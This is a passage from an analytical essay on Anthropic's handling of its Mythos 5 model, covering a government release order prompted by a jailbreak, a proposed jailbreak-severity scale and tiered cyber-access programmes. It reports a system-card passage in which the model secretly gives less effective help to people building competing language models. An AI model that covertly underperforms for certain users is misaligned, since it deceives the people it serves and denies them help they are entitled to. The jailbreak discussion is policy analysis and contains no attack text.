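But officials may have relied partly on Anthropic's own warnings, so their alarm is not fully independent evidence. If Anthropic's tests were right, Haiku 4.5 can already write what the jailbreak that prompted the order produced, so that jailbreak is weak evidence of how dangerous Mythos 5 is. Anthropic may still have exaggerated in April, and the government may then have taken the warning more seriously than Anthropic wanted.

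Anthropic's response to the order also counts against the charge that it wanted to keep control of AI for itself. In its statement that day, Anthropic objected to how the government had acted but still said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic would be unlikely to ask for a law giving governments this power if it wanted the final say itself.

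Someone who suspects regulatory capture could answer that large companies do well under rules they help to write. After the order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
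- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could obtain the technique.

These are sensible questions, and a shared scale could make the government's decisions more predictable. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion, so the company was proposing a standard that favoured its side of the June dispute.

A less prominent restriction in Fable 5 is better evidence that Anthropic wanted control. Willison quoted a passage from the system card in which Anthropic said the model would give less effective help to people building advanced language models, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reasons were that recent models could speed up their own development and that it didn't want to help those most willing to break its ban on using Claude to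 build competing models. The concern may have been sincere, but secretly hindering competitors protects Anthropic's commercial position much more directly than blocking cyberattacks does.

### Wider access from August

On 21 August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security, a tool that business customers on its Enterprise plan use to scan their own code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic reasoned that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack. It was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in a similar way. Such tools could help organisations that have no security researchers, though a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker who has stolen the code.

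Anthropic widened direct access on 6 October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained that the company's public models still blocked most cyber work, but that defenders needed the most powerful capabilities. The programme now had three levels, all including Mythos 5.1. Project Glasswing members moved to the highest level. The table gives the terms from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

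| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
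| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The new terms address much of the complaint about smaller defenders' access. An open-source maintainer with a paid personal plan can now apply to use a Mythos-class model after proving their identity. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work.

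This came almost six months after OpenAI said it was extending its own scheme to thousands of verified individuals. Independent researchers still cannot get approval to develop exploits unless they belong to a qualifying organisation.

Anthropic still decides who gets access, although it reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Published criteria make its decisions easier to predict than they were in April, but it can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.
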